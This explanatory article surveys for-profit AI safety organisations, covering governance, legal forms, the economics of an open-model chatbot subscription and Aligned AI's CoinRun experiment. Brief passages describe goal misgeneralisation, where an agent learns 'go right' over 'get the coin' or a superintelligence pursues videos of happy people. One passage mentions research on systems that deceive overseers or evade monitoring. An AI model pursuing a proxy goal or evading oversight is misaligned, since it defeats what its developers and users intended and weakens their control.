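# For-profit AI safety organisations: proposals for a "good-guy AGI project" and how such hybrids hold to their mission

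## What a "good-guy AGI project" would be, and the legal forms it could take

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people worried about its arrival have set up organisations that work on making it safe and fund that work by selling products or services such as access to AI models, advice or software tools. These organisations are hybrids because they have a public mission but depend on customers or investors for money. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known examples, and several much smaller firms have tried versions of the idea.

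In November 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, wrote that "there is no good guy group in AGI". He thought a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no suitable project to join, or even one that came close. Another researcher had asked him what a good project would need, and *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives his answer, an early account of what a trustworthy organisation would look like. The institute's staff tried for years to produce a revision they liked, then gave up and published the draft almost unedited in May 2022.

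### Six tests for a project that builds AGI

Yudkowsky's six dimensions, each with a question that an outsider could put to a project, are these:

| Dimension | What it requires | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people with legal and practical control of the AI understand how dangerous it is. | Would the board let its engineers keep a way to erase the system, in case the board itself tried to publish it? |
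| Research closure | The project can keep its discoveries to itself. | Can a researcher hold back a powerful result without suffering for it? |
| Operational security | Outsiders cannot steal the code, or enough knowledge to rebuild it. | Could a foreign intelligence service copy the code without anyone noticing? |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff credibly aim at everyone's good, now and in the far future. | Would the leaders drop a plan they believed in if it risked grave harm to humanity? |
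| Alignment mindset | Everyone expects that giving an AGI the right goals will be very hard, and someone in technical control can invent new ways of doing it. | Can the person who best understands the danger stop the work? |
| Sufficient resources | The project has the money, researchers and computing power to stay ahead of less careful rivals. | Could it spend a year on safety alone and still be in front? |

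He described "token", "improving" and "adequate" performance on each dimension, and a higher level on three of them, though he cared mainly about whether a project was adequate. Token security keeps strangers from wandering through the building. Adequate security keeps the code in a guarded server room with no outside connection, so that even a major government could not steal it undetected without unusual effort.

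These standards are so strict because Yudkowsky expected the first team with an AGI to need at least a year before it could safely use the system for even the limited task of preventing anyone else from destroying the world with another AGI. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures and run it at full power, killing everyone. On that forecast, either a single leak or a rival six months behind would be catastrophic. Someone who expects a slower or more forgiving transition can require much less secrecy and a much shorter lead.

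He thought alignment mindset was the hardest dimension to satisfy, because people who lack it cannot tell who has it. A manager with ordinary caution cannot distinguish a deep safety argument from an empty statement about risk. He concluded that a new project would in practice have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares, though he thought another researcher, Paul Christiano, might also do. This makes the list awkward to use, because it offers names instead of a test for its most important item.

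Neither of the leading labs of 2017 met these standards. DeepMind, which Google owned, came closest on resources. OpenAI did better safety research, but he expected none of it to apply to a real AGI.

Yudkowsky's examples of untrustworthy command bear most directly on commercial organisations. One was Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who expected AGI to turn out friendly without special effort. The other was Elon Musk, then on OpenAI's board, who had apparently wanted to publish even superhuman AI for anyone to use. Both men backed a lab financially. Yet the six dimensions cover only whether a project has enough money. Yudkowsky did not ask where the money comes from or what funders get in return.

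### The smaller question, and why anyone asks it

In *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Watts also asked the more modest question of how someone could do neglected AI safety research in for-profit form. By "neglected" he meant research that would reduce the risks from AI but that existing companies and funders leave largely undone. He suggested a safety lab that sells subscriptions to an openly published model.

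Most of Yudkowsky's conditions no longer apply to this narrower aim. A firm that sells testing software does not need a lead over the rest of the world, and it can publish much of what it learns. Trustworthy command and commitment to the common good still matter, but for the more ordinary reason that investors and founders may want different things. A "good-guy AGI project" in this looser sense is an organisation working on advanced AI that people concerned for the common good could join, or pay, with a clear conscience.

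Grants are less scarce than they were, which weakens the usual case for earning the money instead, which starts from the claim that they are scarce and slow. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by an online grantmaking platform, lists thirteen funders as of 1 November 2026. Their expected giving for the year totals about $1.85 billion, against roughly $570 million in 2025, with some double counting and some gaps in the earlier figure. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so a research group that Coefficient turns down has far fewer alternatives than the total suggests.

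How long a group waits for funding depends on how much it wants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants, takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000. Coefficient gives a limit of three months for decisions on its open calls. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round in April and published its recommendations at the end of September. Two of the five largest funders on Manifund's list, the OpenAI Foundation and the Astralis Foundation, don't accept applications for safety work. When a new fund let anyone apply, 581 applicants competed for $1 million, and 33 received an average of about $30,000 each.

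Grants of that size pay for a researcher's time but not for much computing power, which safety research increasingly needs. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn estimated that one could spend between $10 million and $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He meant systems that design and run their own tests of AI models, attack the models to find weaknesses, or monitor them in use, and that improve as their operators spend more. A single programme at the top of that range would use up all the expected 2026 giving of every funder on Manifund's list except the three largest.

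Investors can supply sums like these. *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* argues that a company's growth is not limited by donors' generosity, though it concedes that any one venture-backed company will probably fail. But philanthropic funders have begun to work at this scale too. In September 2026 Coefficient invited founders of new safety organisations to ask for anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million, so the need for large sums is no longer a decisive reason to choose a company.

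Donors cannot easily give a safety organisation information about how AI fails in daily use. Companies that deploy AI see those failures, and Hobbhahn expects a supplier to learn from them in ways an outside researcher cannot. *AI safety needs startups* adds that a business can more easily get its monitoring software installed in sensitive industries. In a scathing reply to that post, a commenter wrote that safety companies so far have almost always ended up making things worse. Hobbhahn himself warns that seeking profit can pull a company away from the core problem, and a longer version of *The case for AGI safety products* grants that many kinds of safety research do not suit a company at all.

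### Four legal forms

Founders who want both a mission and an income have to choose a legal form, which determines who may take the profits and who may remove the management. The rules below are mostly American because most of these organisations are based in the US.

A nonprofit may sell things and make a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus to the people who control it, such as founders, directors or managers. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this rule the non-distribution constraint in 1980. He used it to explain why nonprofits exist, arguing that people who cannot judge the quality of what they are paying for have more reason to trust a seller if the people who control it cannot take the surplus. Parents choosing a college are a standard example.

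CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) disputes how much Hansmann's reasoning explains today. Applicants can now learn a great deal about universities from rankings, and most dentists run for-profit practices even though their patients can seldom judge the work. Hansmann's reasoning still applies well to safety research, because hardly anyone who pays for the research can check whether it made a future system safer. But a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it cannot raise money by offering investors a part of its future profits.

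An ordinary company can raise money from investors, who ask for control in exchange. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual bargain in a start-up that takes venture capital. The investors receive board seats and preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid before other shareholders. Together they often hold most of the votes. Through the board they can hire and dismiss managers, approve the budget and steer the company towards a sale. If the business disappoints and needs rescuing, new investors may install their own board.

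A founder's mission counts least when the company is sold. In Delaware, whose law governs most large American start-ups, directors selling control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available for the stockholders. Lawyers call this the *Revlon* duty, after the case that established it. It gives the board a strong legal reason to favour a buyer who offers 5% more than its rival, even if that buyer intends to close the safety team.

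### The public benefit corporation

In 2013, Delaware created a corporate form meant to loosen that obligation. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit corporation, or PBC, as a for-profit corporation that intends to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Its charter must name at least one specific benefit. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement of how well it has done. It doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

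The duty to balance is hard to enforce because very few people can sue over it. Plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares, which in a private company worth $10 billion is a stake of $200 million. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%, so many more stockholders could sue after the company goes public. People without shares cannot sue, even if a PBC's charter promises safe AI for humanity, because the directors owe the intended beneficiaries no duty under these provisions.

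Even when a stockholder qualifies to sue, the directors have a low standard to meet. Under the Delaware Code, a balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

On 29 July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery issued its first written decision applying these rules to a change of control. The dispute concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students and had run short of cash in early 2025. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) reports the central holding that directors of a PBC need not seek the best price when control changes hands. The court then dismissed every claim against the defendants under the protection for informed and disinterested decisions, as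 Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* explains.

The ruling lets a safety company's board turn down a richer, more reckless buyer with some confidence, but it gives much the same protection to a board that prefers that buyer, so long as the board can describe its choice as a balance of interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account of the company's own governance as a PBC, makes a similar criticism of the form, which allows directors to weigh the public interest without making them answerable to the public. Who elects the directors therefore matters more than the wording of the charter.

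### A nonprofit that owns a company

Founders can also combine two forms by putting a nonprofit in control of a business. Eldar and Ørberg (2026) argue in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that people do this for two different reasons. In an income-generating arrangement, the company makes money and the nonprofit spends it on charity. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the American food company Newman's Own work this way. In a socially oriented arrangement, the mission lies in how the company itself behaves, and the nonprofit oversees it. OpenAI had this arrangement before its restructuring in 2025. The clothing company Patagonia does both. Its profits go to environmental causes, and a trust controls how it makes its clothes.

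Each arrangement can fail in a different way. Managers of an income-generating company can reinvest every dollar for years, so the company grows while the charity receives nothing. A socially oriented company can gradually abandon its purpose without changing its charter, a process usually called mission drift. Eldar and Ørberg think the danger is greatest when outside investors own part of the company, even a minority stake. A nonprofit with enough votes to control the company may still give in to investors because the business needs the next round of investment to survive.

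Under American tax law, safety groups funded by one rich donor usually count as private foundations. A private foundation that keeps more than 20% of a business can face a tax of up to 200% on the excess. It may own a company outright if, among other conditions, the company distributes all its net operating income, but the company then can't have outside investors. Nonprofits with broader support face few such limits.

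### Four questions to put to any hybrid

An organisation's legal form determines some of what it can do, and its customers, investors and leaders determine the rest. Four questions help distinguish one hybrid from another.

1. What does it sell? The product may be safety research, a tool that came out of such research, or something with no connection to safety whose only purpose is to bring in money.
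2. How does the money reach safety research? Sometimes the paid work is itself the research. Otherwise there has to be a cross-subsidy, in which profit from one activity pays for another that earns nothing. That requires a profit, and someone with both the power and the wish to hand it over.
3. Who can overrule whom? The formal answer lies in the rules on who elects the board, who can dismiss the chief executive and who can sue. The practical answer also depends on who could bring the organisation down by withdrawing money, staff or computing power.
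4. What happens when profit and safety conflict? Charters and mission statements are weak evidence here, since founders write them before the conflict arrives. A contract refused or a product delayed at real cost is much better evidence, and so is a research programme that survived a bad year.

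## A safety organisation that sells access to an open model

Many people who worry about advanced AI pay around $20 a month to one of the companies building it, because they find its chatbot useful. Watts suggested a safety lab that would sell them a chatbot subscription instead. The lab would run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that others can run it on their own machines. Watts suggested Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, or Llama, made by Meta. Customers would pay $15 to $25 a month through a small website, and any profit would go to safety research.

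Such a lab's whole business would be inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, so it would not have to train anything itself. Anyone can download Alibaba's and Meta's models for free, so neither company would earn anything from the lab's subscriptions.

The post is short and tentative. Watts admitted not knowing the profit margins, which determine whether the plan would raise any money, and guessed that only some people would care where their subscription money went. Watts also doubted that an existing safety group should try it, because the business might "corrupt" the group over time. A new organisation would at least avoid putting an existing group's research at risk.

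### Whether a donation would do as much

One commenter saw no need for the service and advised Watts not to worry about paying an "evil company" $20 a month for a useful tool. The commenter thought anyone who did worry could more than make up for the harm by giving $10 a year to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work. That donation equals $1 for every $24 spent on the subscription.

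When another reader asked where the ratio came from, the commenter admitted to not having thought about it, then suggested multiplying the price of the subscription by total safety spending and dividing by total capabilities spending. This assumes that a 1% rise in spending on safety cancels the harm of a 1% rise in spending on more capable AI. By this rule, a $10 donation is enough if the world spends at least 24 times as much on capabilities as on safety.

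It almost certainly does. Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, put the safety community's yearly spending at $30 million to $100 million and forecast that the companies training the most capable models would spend $66 billion in 2026. With those figures, a subscriber would owe 11 to 36 cents a year under the rule. Using Manifund's much larger total for 2026 safety giving, $1.85 billion, raises the amount to about $6.70. Oddly, a subscriber owes more when other donors have already given more. The rule also depends on the assumption that equal percentages cancel, and the commenter gave no argument for it.

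Dickens tried to estimate the harm more directly. An extra dollar of revenue raises an AI company's valuation by perhaps $7, and companies tend to raise new capital worth 5% to 20% of their valuation, so the dollar leads to between 35 cents and $1.40 of extra spending. Dickens divided this by the industry's total spending to find the subscriber's share of the harm. He then multiplied that share by the cost of undoing all the harm, which he guessed at 10 to 100 times what the safety community spends now.

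The median result was 6 cents per dollar, or about $14 a year on a $20 plan, which is close to the commenter's figure. The mean was 87 cents per dollar, or about $209 a year, because a small chance of very large harm raises the average. Someone who cares about expected harm should use the mean, and by that measure a $10 donation falls far short. Dickens decided to match his spending dollar for dollar, though he wrote that he had "no clue" what undoing the harm would cost.

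An older post, *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, puts less weight on the amount of money. It acknowledges that $20 a month is little to a company spending hundreds of millions on training, but treats other people's commitments to donate as a signal that they care. Subscribing to a safety lab could send a similar signal if enough people did it to be noticed.

A commenter in the thread also suggested that AI companies add a checkbox letting customers direct all the revenue from their subscription to safety research, and thought there was some chance Anthropic would do it. Watts called it a "killer feature" but guessed that perhaps 100 people would care.

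Earmarking revenue for safety may not increase safety spending, because money is fungible. A company might plan to spend $100 million on safety next year and have customers tick the box on subscriptions worth $5 million. It could put that $5 million into the safety budget, take out $5 million of its own and spend it on training a larger model. It would keep its promise to every customer and still spend $100 million on safety. The box adds money only if the earmarked revenue exceeds what the company would have spent anyway, or if the company fixes its own contribution in advance and sticks to it. An auditor could check the second condition against last year's budget, but nobody can observe the budget the company would have chosen without the box. Dickens likewise saw no strong reason to expect that more revenue for AI companies would mean more spending on alignment.

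A separate safety lab partly avoids this problem because it has no capabilities budget that the money could end up in. Its donors could still cut their grants once they saw it earning money from subscriptions.

### The arithmetic of a $20 subscription

Five numbers determine how much the lab would have left for research:

Yearly surplus = 12 × subscribers × (price − payment fees − inference cost) − fixed costs

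At a price of $20 a month, with card fees of $0.90 and inference costs of $6, each subscriber contributes $13.10 a month, or $157.20 a year. If fixed costs are $600,000 a year for a few engineers, customer support and legal work, the service breaks even at about 3,820 subscribers, with nothing left for research. Each researcher, at an assumed $250,000 a year including overheads, requires about 1,590 more subscribers. The price is in the middle of Watts's range, but the fees and costs are guesses.

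A lower price sharply reduces the margin on each subscriber, because the cost of serving them stays the same. Proton, a Swiss privacy company that sells a chatbot built on open models, charges $12.99 a month for its Plus plan, according to Thurrott's *Proton Announces Lumo 2.0*. A safety lab that matched this price would need more than twice as many subscribers. The table below assumes card fees of 3% plus 30 cents and keeps other costs unchanged.

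| Monthly price | Yearly contribution per subscriber | Subscribers to break even | Further subscribers per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.99 (Proton's price) | $75.60 | 7,940 | 3,310 |
| $15 | $99.00 | 6,060 | 2,530 |
| $20 | $157.20 | 3,820 | 1,590 |
| $25 | $215.40 | 2,790 | 1,160 |

Inference cost is the hardest input to guess. Providers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, for both what the user sends and what the model writes. If a provider charged $2 per million tokens on average, $6 would buy three million tokens a month. That is plenty for conversation, since it covers 20 exchanges a day of 5,000 tokens each. A coding agent, which works through long programming tasks with little supervision, can use that many tokens in an afternoon.

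A flat monthly price therefore attracts the customers who cost most to serve. The owner of one small software business found that the tokens used under a flat-rate Anthropic plan would have cost $2,422.13 at list prices. A large company can lose money on such users in order to grow, but a small lab can't. If 2% of its subscribers each cost $200 a month, the average inference cost per subscriber would rise from $6 to $9.88, and the lab would need about 5,420 subscribers to break even. Usage limits would prevent this but would also drive away the people who rely on AI most.

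The lab could rent its own servers instead of paying by the token, but it would pay for them even when they were idle. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they need 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has, so the lab would need two such servers to run one copy. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, the pair would cost about $29,200 a month. The assumed $6 per subscriber comes to only $22,920 for 3,820 subscribers. A server can work on many requests at once, which gives large sellers a lasting advantage. If the two servers could handle twice as many subscribers, the cost would fall to $3.82 each.

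A small team can do the technical work. SCRP (2026), a computing service in the economics department of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, runs GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for its own users. A bug in the software that runs the model limited the model to 300,000 tokens of text at once, which is still several novels' worth.

The formula leaves out the cost of replacing subscribers who cancel. If 5% of 3,820 subscribers cancel each month, the lab must find 191 new ones a month to keep its total steady. At $50 of advertising for each, that costs about $115,000 a year, nearly half the cost of employing a researcher.

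Other firms can sell the same open model, so competition pushes its price down towards the cost of inference. The big companies also compete with low-priced models of their own. In late 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, recorded Google's launch of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in its family. Most of the $13.10 margin would therefore have to come from customers willing to pay extra because of where the money goes, and that extra would in effect be a donation.

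This suggests a fairer comparison than the one in the thread. With 10,000 subscribers, the lab would have $972,000 a year for research, or about $97 from each. If the same people bought access to the model at cost elsewhere and donated the difference, research would receive about $157 from each. The lab therefore raises more for research only if fewer than about 62% of its subscribers would have made that donation. That seems likely, because few people would calculate the difference and donate it. With 5,000 subscribers, however, the lab has only $37 from each for research, and the threshold drops to 24%.

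A hundred customers, the number Watts imagined ticking the checkbox, would bring in $15,720 a year before fixed costs. A volunteer could perhaps run a service of that size by reselling someone else's inference, but the income wouldn't support a research organisation.

A service that did grow would create the pressure that Watts feared. At 10,000 subscribers it would pay for almost four researchers. If the lab then refused a class of dangerous requests and a tenth of its customers left, it would lose $157,200 a year, more than half of one researcher's cost, and the managers would know whose job was at risk.

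### Proton and other sellers with a public mission

Proton's chatbot, Lumo, is the closest existing thing to Watts's lab. Proton began with encrypted email. In 2024 its co-founder Andy Yen and two early colleagues gave a new nonprofit, the Proton Foundation, enough shares to make it the majority shareholder, heise online's *Proton* reports. According to Startupticker.ch, Yen said this made the wish that Proton put people ahead of profits "irrevocable".

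The company has a record of spending on its mission. It offers its VPN, a service that hides a user's internet traffic, even in places where this loses money. It also develops free encryption software and donates to privacy and free-expression projects. So a nonprofit-controlled business can subsidise work that earns nothing, at least when its founders want it to.

Proton launched Lumo in July 2025 and released version 2.0 in June 2026. TechRadar found in the privacy policy that Lumo runs on several models, including Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5.2. Lumo has a free version, a Plus plan, a professional plan at $14.99 a month and a business plan at $24.99 per user. Proton reports 10 million users since the launch and, according to CyberInsider, says that thousands of organisations use Lumo.

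Those figures show wide interest in a chatbot from a company with a mission, but they include people who pay nothing. If Watts's lab had 20 free users for every subscriber and each free user cost 50 cents a month, they would use up $10 of the $13.10 margin on each subscriber, and break-even would rise to about 16,100 subscribers. Proton can also advertise Lumo to its existing email users, an advantage a new lab would not have.

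Yen says that for many purposes users can no longer tell Lumo's best model from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. TechRadar, however, thought Lumo still had limitations compared with newer frontier models, though it called it arguably the most private service available to most people.

Proton also describes Lumo as open source. The European Open Source AI Index, which checks such descriptions, called Lumo the least open "open" assistant it had ever listed. A safety lab would face harder questions about its claims, because its customers would be paying for research they could not see or judge. It would help to publish accounts showing how much of each subscription reached researchers, which a small lab could do cheaply.

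Proton's customers benefit directly because nobody reads their conversations, whereas Watts's would get a clear conscience, which fewer people may pay for. The two benefits also partly conflict. Hobbhahn argues that suppliers learn from how AI fails in daily use, but a lab could learn this way only if it studied its customers' conversations, which it couldn't do if it promised Proton's level of privacy.

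Some buyers seem to choose AI tools partly on ethical grounds. The reviewer in Engadget's *With Lumo, Proton thinks it can carve a place* had come to use Lumo more often than ChatGPT or Claude, partly out of a wish for more ethical tools. In 2026 the Irish Examiner opinion piece *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* urged readers to cancel because of OpenAI's political ties and its part in a $125 million lobbying effort against state AI laws. That complaint has little to do with the risk of losing control of advanced AI, but it comes from outside the small group Watts had in mind, and a reader who agreed with it might be just as willing to pay a safety lab.

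Public-interest organisations might be steadier customers than individuals. *Running open LLM models* (2025), by the British civic technology charity mySociety, gives practical reasons to avoid closed models: the supplier may withdraw the model or raise the price, and the user has no control over how it works. Open models reduce those risks no matter who runs them, so a charity concerned only with those risks could choose the cheapest host.

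Public-interest projects may also compete for the same customers. Current AI, a partnership founded at the Paris AI summit in 2025, wants to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to proprietary AI. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes its first product, Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot built on the Swiss open model Apertus. With that much funding, Current AI would not need to make a profit on each customer.

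### Staying behind the frontier on purpose

Watts also liked the idea of an "explicitly fast follower project", a developer that deliberately stays somewhat behind the most capable models. It would try to get ahead on whatever helps safety or security and stay average on everything else. Watts thought it was probably fine to build better user interfaces, but was wary of improving scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, because good scaffolding can make a model much more capable. The hope is to sell a useful product without speeding up the race to build the most capable models, an aim that many people attributed to Anthropic in its early years.

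Watts admitted to not knowing where all the lines should go, and they are hard to draw in security. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to build working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find such flaws, so a follower that raced ahead on security would be improving both attack and defence. It could watch for misuse if it ran the model on its own servers, but not once it had published the weights.

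The best open models are already close enough to closed ones for ordinary customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had taken Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. By contrast, they thought nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that caused a stir in January 2025, for valuable work.

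How far open models trail depends on the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general capability index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and puts GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, 3.4 months behind. The gap is wider on some skills. In the autumn Epoch AI found open models six to seven months behind on cyber tasks and about seven months behind at judging photographs of furniture assembly.

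Public tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the test questions were public, but by eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, reports that in practice the models also handle very long inputs less well, and users must restart their agents more often.

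Extrapolation has not reliably predicted the gap between open and closed models. In mid-2026, *Prediction* (2026), by Doubleword, a company that sells inference, drew a straight line through two years of shrinking lags that reached zero around 3 December 2026. That date has passed, and the best open models are still months behind the best closed ones.

Following can be much cheaper than leading. Epoch AI described DeepSeek-R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A follower can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. Customers often save less. In July 2026 the median leading open model cost only about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

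A lab that only runs other developers' open models pays nothing for training, but it depends on those developers to keep publishing. It must also compete with models that customers can run themselves. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. A lab offering a model twelve months behind the frontier would be charging for something that technically minded customers could run at home.

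Watts raised the main objection to the strategy, which concerns recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces better AI. If leading companies can use their best models to speed up their own work, their lead will keep growing, and a follower that meant to stay slightly behind will end up far behind. Watts thought this argument was too clever, given how many mediocre AI companies were selling products of comparable quality. Watts bet that staying slightly behind would remain much cheaper than leading, and that the difference would not matter for many uses.

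The evidence so far neither confirms nor refutes the objection. Epoch AI had earlier measured an average lag of three months, or about 7 points on its index, and by May 2026 it had grown to four months and 8 points. A change that small could easily be noise. The comparisons also cover only released models, so they would miss a lead that a company built by using a stronger model internally, where self-improvement would show first.

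A wider gap would hurt the lab's research before it hurt sales. Customers who want help with letters and spreadsheets might hardly notice that their model was a year old. But researchers studying how the most capable systems deceive their overseers or evade monitoring would need access to those systems, and a lab that trailed the leading developers would not have them.

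## Three early companies: Aligned AI, Conjecture and AE Studio

Watts's lab would sell chatbot subscriptions and spend the profit on research its customers would never use. Three companies have connected sales and safety research in other ways. Aligned AI, which Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded in Oxford, set out to sell the results of its research. Conjecture, in London, took money from investors and built products alongside its research. AE Studio, an American software consultancy, spends profit from client work on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

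### Aligned AI's central idea

AI systems often learn something simpler than what their trainers had in mind. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a program that learns to tell wolves from foxes. In its training pictures, every wolf stands on snow and every fox on grass, so the program can fit them most easily by labelling white pictures "wolf" and green pictures "fox". This rule gets every training picture right, but it would label a wolf in a meadow a fox.

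The same thing can happen when the world changes. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and coincided with everything else people meant by death. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. An AI police officer using the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for murder. Franklin and colleagues call this "model splintering", because features that used to occur together no longer do, and the old label stops fitting. Their remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend a concept to a new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

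Aligned AI's approach was to have the program keep more than one rule. The wolf program could keep one rule about background colour and another about the animal's shape, since both fit the training pictures. It would then apply both rules to new, unlabelled pictures. The rules disagree on a wolf in a meadow, which shows that the training pictures didn't settle which rule was meant. The program can then act cautiously or have a person specify the intended rule.

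Armstrong thought the same ambiguity could be catastrophic in a very capable AI. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question session from March 2022, the company described someone showing a superintelligence videos of happy people, hoping it would keep people happy. The AI might conclude that it should produce more such videos, a goal that fits the evidence better. It would be safer for the AI to consider both possibilities and pursue both goals.

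One reader doubted that this could work outside small examples. If an AI were trained on a room containing only a chessboard and then left the room, the reader argued, it would form concepts that its trainers had never imagined and couldn't review. Armstrong replied that an AI that knew how easily human values go wrong would behave much more cautiously. The reader then asked how long it should wait before acting, and whether it would have to list every value people might hold. These questions matter because pursuing several possible goals protects people only if the right goal is among them.

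### The coin experiment

Aligned AI's best-known result comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts on the left, avoids monsters and lava, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. For their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a program on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then tested the program on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

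The program had learned to go right. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it. It still got the coin in 59.13% of levels because it often ran into the coin on the way. A program that chose at random between different ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50%.

Aligned AI's own player used the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, in four steps:

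1. The player explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 moments of play.
2. ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training, and produced two candidate goals. One matched "go right" and the other matched "get the coin".
3. A person looked at a typical winning image for each goal and picked the coin.
4. The player practised on the new levels for 100,000 time steps, using the chosen goal as its own estimate of the reward.

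The researchers also tried a "prudent" version that skipped the third step and pursued the average of the two goals, much as Armstrong had suggested for the videos of happy people.

| Player | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over moving right at random |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% | |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
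| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

With 50,000 test levels, luck in the choice of levels can't explain these gaps. The ACE player also turned back for coins that the standard player ignored, which is more direct evidence that it had learned a different goal. But it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Unlike the standard player, it had also practised on the new kind of level. That practice was tiny compared with the 200 million steps of the original training, so it probably explains little of the gain, though a test of a standard player with equal practice would have shown how much.

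CoinRun is also an easy case, because only two goals were plausible and a person could tell them apart at a glance. Results from one video game are very little evidence for Armstrong and colleagues' claim that ACE "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation", their term for a capable system pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting.

ACE was proprietary, so other researchers could not easily check whether it scales. Armstrong and colleagues said that it used unlabelled data and a deliberately varied set of hypotheses, but they did not publish the algorithm. Gorman told Fortune that a patent was pending (Kahn, 2023, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*). A company that sells its safety research has good reason to keep the details secret, which makes the research less useful to everyone who isn't a customer.

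The company also had reason to make the result sound better than it was. In its press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, it announced that ACE worked out the goal "just as a human would", but didn't mention that a person had chosen the goal for the highest-scoring player. The version without that help gained about 10 points over random movement instead of 16.

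### Selling alignment as a service

During the question session, a reader asked why Aligned AI was not a charity. Gorman replied that she had often asked Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AI systems people were building. He would say that DeepMind and OpenAI would put it there, and she would ask, "But what about everybody else?" She called Aligned AI their answer to that question. She also wanted to recruit talented people who would otherwise take a well-paid job elsewhere and donate part of their salary.

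The reader also asked whether anyone would buy the product if no law required it. Gorman compared it to the design software that engineers use for bridges and skyscrapers, which they buy voluntarily because they don't want their structures to collapse. AI companies would likewise pay to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

The comparison works well for failures that a customer would notice and pay to prevent. If a bank's AI turns away good borrowers, the bank loses money and may buy a tool to fix the problem. The comparison works much less well for existential risk, which Aligned AI's founders gave as their reason for starting the company. A bank has little reason to pay for protection against a system that some other firm might build in ten years.

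In *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, Armstrong (2022) planned to get from the first kind of failure to the second. The company would start with "alignment as a service for more limited AIs", so that its methods would spread widely before anyone developed AGI. He argued that ordinary companies also want algorithms that stay reliable in new situations and ask for guidance when unsure.

Readers liked the ambition but questioned the business. One asked what sort of AI the company could align today, and roughly what it would charge for a language model with 20 billion parameters. Another thought it would be hard to persuade companies to pay for an unfamiliar service, and suggested selling alignment together with help on bias and privacy, which companies already bought. This reader added that AI companies would rather show their algorithms to one supplier than to several, and advised hiring people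 who were good at selling, since persuasion might be as hard as the technical work. A third was slightly worried that immediate deployments would distract the company from problems specific to AGI.

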